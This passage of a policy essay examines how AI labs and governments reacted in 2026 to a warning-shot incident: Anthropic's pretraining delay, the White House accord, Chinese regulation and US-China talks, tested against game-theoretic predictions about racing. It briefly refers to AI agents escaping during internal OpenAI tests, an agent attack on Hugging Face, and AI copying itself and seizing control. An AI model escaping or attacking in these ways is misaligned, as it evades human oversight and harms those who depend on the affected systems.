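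Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting "embedded evaluators", outsiders who have roughly the same access as an employee and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Banks sometimes have government supervisors who work this way. Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher who thinks the proposed slowdown is bound to fail, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported the essay and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that temporary changes of pace were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

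### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei states that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. The delay should therefore not count as a response to the warning shot, although Amodei's September essay suggests that the attack had already made Anthropic's leaders more cautious in general.

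Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay matters much less. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that in the group's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the forecasters suspect is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November.

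The estimate leaves out part of the delay's purpose. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could reduce the danger even if the next model arrived almost on time. But if the forecasters are right, the company gave up much less than six weeks of its lead. Three days would be about 3% of a three-month lead.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimated what such waits would achieve if companies kept to them as AI research accelerated.

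| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. Lifland's larger objection is that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, no American company or government could gain enough time by acting alone. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate.

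In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is close to what Tan calls the saviour premium, in which a developer hurries because it trusts itself more than its rivals. Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush out safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and says the strategy is to set an example that competitors will copy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that by staying in front, Anthropic encourages competitors to copy its speed as well.

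The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the delay, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in a newsletter. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors viewed the decision, and the shares had been unusually low the week before. Investors may also have thought, like Lifland, that the delay would change little.

### What Washington did

The US government first resisted the idea of slowing down. Goertzel describes the White House as pushing back against Amodei's September essay. On 29 September, though, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments.

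In October the government's AI task force began work and told the companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This looks like a response to the July attack on Hugging Face, which didn't know for several days whose agents were responsible. What prompted the accord is less clear, because by late September the government also faced the employees' statement, the essay from Anthropic and a surge of public attention to extinction risk.

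On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December, each company has to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies face no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

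In Tan's terms, the accord does little to change the payoffs. A careless developer faces no greater penalty, and the runner-up gets no share of the prize. Auditors could still help if they gave each company reason to believe its rivals were also being careful. But none of the six companies is Chinese, so the accord cannot reassure anyone whose main fear is China.

### Other governments and China

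A wider group of governments had met in Paris in February 2025, well before the incident. About 60 countries, including France, Canada and China, signed a non-binding statement calling for AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy, among other aims. The statement set no limits on risk. The United States and Britain declined to sign.

China's binding rules predate the United States' accord. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require companies to assess the security of services offered to the public that could influence opinion, and to register their algorithms with the authorities. The measures also require content to uphold "core socialist values", which does more to protect the government from criticism than to protect people from a runaway AI. They exempt research that a company has not offered to the public, so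 similar rules would not have covered the internal OpenAI tests in which agents escaped.

Chinese officials have acknowledged that people might lose control of AI. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, includes the possibility of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to seize control from humans. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments. Neither document shows how much speed anyone would give up for safety. American executives have also described the danger in strong terms while continuing to build more capable models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues mention that critics of a moratorium use this plan as an example.

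DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, a month after signing the commitments. Publishing weights lets outsiders study a model, but it also lets them remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the model if a problem appears. Meta has published weights too, so the practice is not unique to China.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI accidents. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, around the time of a state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes this in a note to the second essay. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI for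 a deliberate attack, but it would not reveal whether the other had slowed its AI development.

A formal agreement to slow down would have to overcome suspicion of American motives. A Fudan University analysis accepts that a pause would need verification and the participation of both the United States and China, but it presents Anthropic's proposal as part of a broader strategy that includes defence work and lobbying. The Soviet Union distrusted the 1946 American plan for international control of nuclear energy for similar reasons. Anthropic gives such suspicions some support by calling for both cooperation on safety and restrictions on chip exports to China.

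### Does public worry constrain democratic leaders?

If voters fear AI, elected leaders should have a reason for caution that an autocrat lacks. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. That year about 60% supported a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. By late 2025, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for that position, commissioned this poll, but Roussel and colleagues report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the result.

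Public support for a pause did not produce one in 2023, or a law requiring one in the next three years. People may tell a pollster they favour a pause without voting on the issue, and they cannot easily punish a decision they never hear about. Few voters would have known in June 2026 that OpenAI was testing hackers with weak safeguards. An accident that became public may have mattered more than years of general worry. The White House criticised Amodei's essay, then signed the accord within about three weeks, though nobody has shown that public opinion was the reason.

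Voters may still have an effect. Parekh notes in a second newsletter that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Amodei has proposed principles for a law that would let the government block dangerous training runs. If Congress passed such a law, it would be much better evidence that democracy restrains AI developers than a voluntary accord that the companies helped shape.

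### How the two predictions fared

The year's events were consistent with Tan's prediction, but they were a weak test of it. OpenAI paused some work partly because of the incident, which goes against the strictest version of the prediction, in which fear makes no difference. However, nobody stopped building more capable models, and the pauses were short enough that a leading company could take one without losing its place. Players in Tan's model can only deploy or wait, so it is of little use for analyzing a developer that pauses for three days.

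There is also no good evidence that the warning shot sped up the race, as Tan thought it might. AI did advance faster from the summer onwards, but Amodei attributes this mainly to AI's growing role in AI research, which began before anyone knew about the attack.

Roussel and colleagues can point to the number of senior people who now say that slowing down may be necessary. Their model distinguishes a world in which each side would pause if it trusted the other to do so from one in which each would race regardless. Developers who lack trust race in both worlds, so we cannot tell which one we are in from their conduct alone. Their attitude to inspection is more informative, because proof that rivals have stopped is valuable to a developer that wants to pause but of little use to one that would race regardless. Anthropic's embedded evaluators and the employees' call for tools to slow AI therefore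 fit the more hopeful account, as does the complaint in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that no lab can slow down alone.

But a company might support inspection to improve its reputation or to hold back competitors. These are also mostly statements by companies, whereas Roussel and colleagues made their prediction about states. Neither the United States nor China has offered to stop developing superintelligence if the other does.

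### Regime type or position in the race

These events do not show whether a democracy or an autocracy tolerates more risk. The United States disclosed a serious accident, allowed outsiders to study it and published their findings, and China did nothing comparable. But China regulated AI services by law, while the United States relied on promises. The investigators had access because OpenAI chose to invite them, and a less open American company could have refused. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and gave it the right to remove confidential details. They also acknowledge having worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from asking for help.

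Companies made most of the important choices on both sides. OpenAI paused training, Anthropic delayed a run and DeepSeek published its weights, and there is no sign that a head of government ordered any of this. The two American companies operate under the same political system, but OpenAI paused partly because of an accident, while Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay.

The United States and China differ in their competitive position as well as their political system. China has less computing power, and its models are some months behind. It might cut corners to catch up, as the laggard does in the model by Roussel and colleagues. It might equally support limits that would hold back the leader while doing China little harm. China's position could therefore explain either recklessness or caution without reference to its political system.

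The two countries differ in both respects, so no statistical method can separate the effects. Other countries help only a little. France and Canada signed the 2025 Paris statement and the United States did not, though all three are democracies, so democracy cannot be the whole explanation. Being behind cannot be the whole explanation either, because Britain is behind the United States and also declined to sign. The American refusal fits the idea that the leading country avoids commitments that might limit it, but a single refusal fits other explanations too.

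Even a clear difference between the American and Chinese governments' attitudes to safety would reveal little about personalist rule, because China under Xi is a borderline case and the Chinese companies that make day-to-day safety decisions compete with one another much as American ones do. Researchers would learn more if Chinese developers took the lead, because they could then see whether each government's attitude to safety depends on its political system or on its place in the race.
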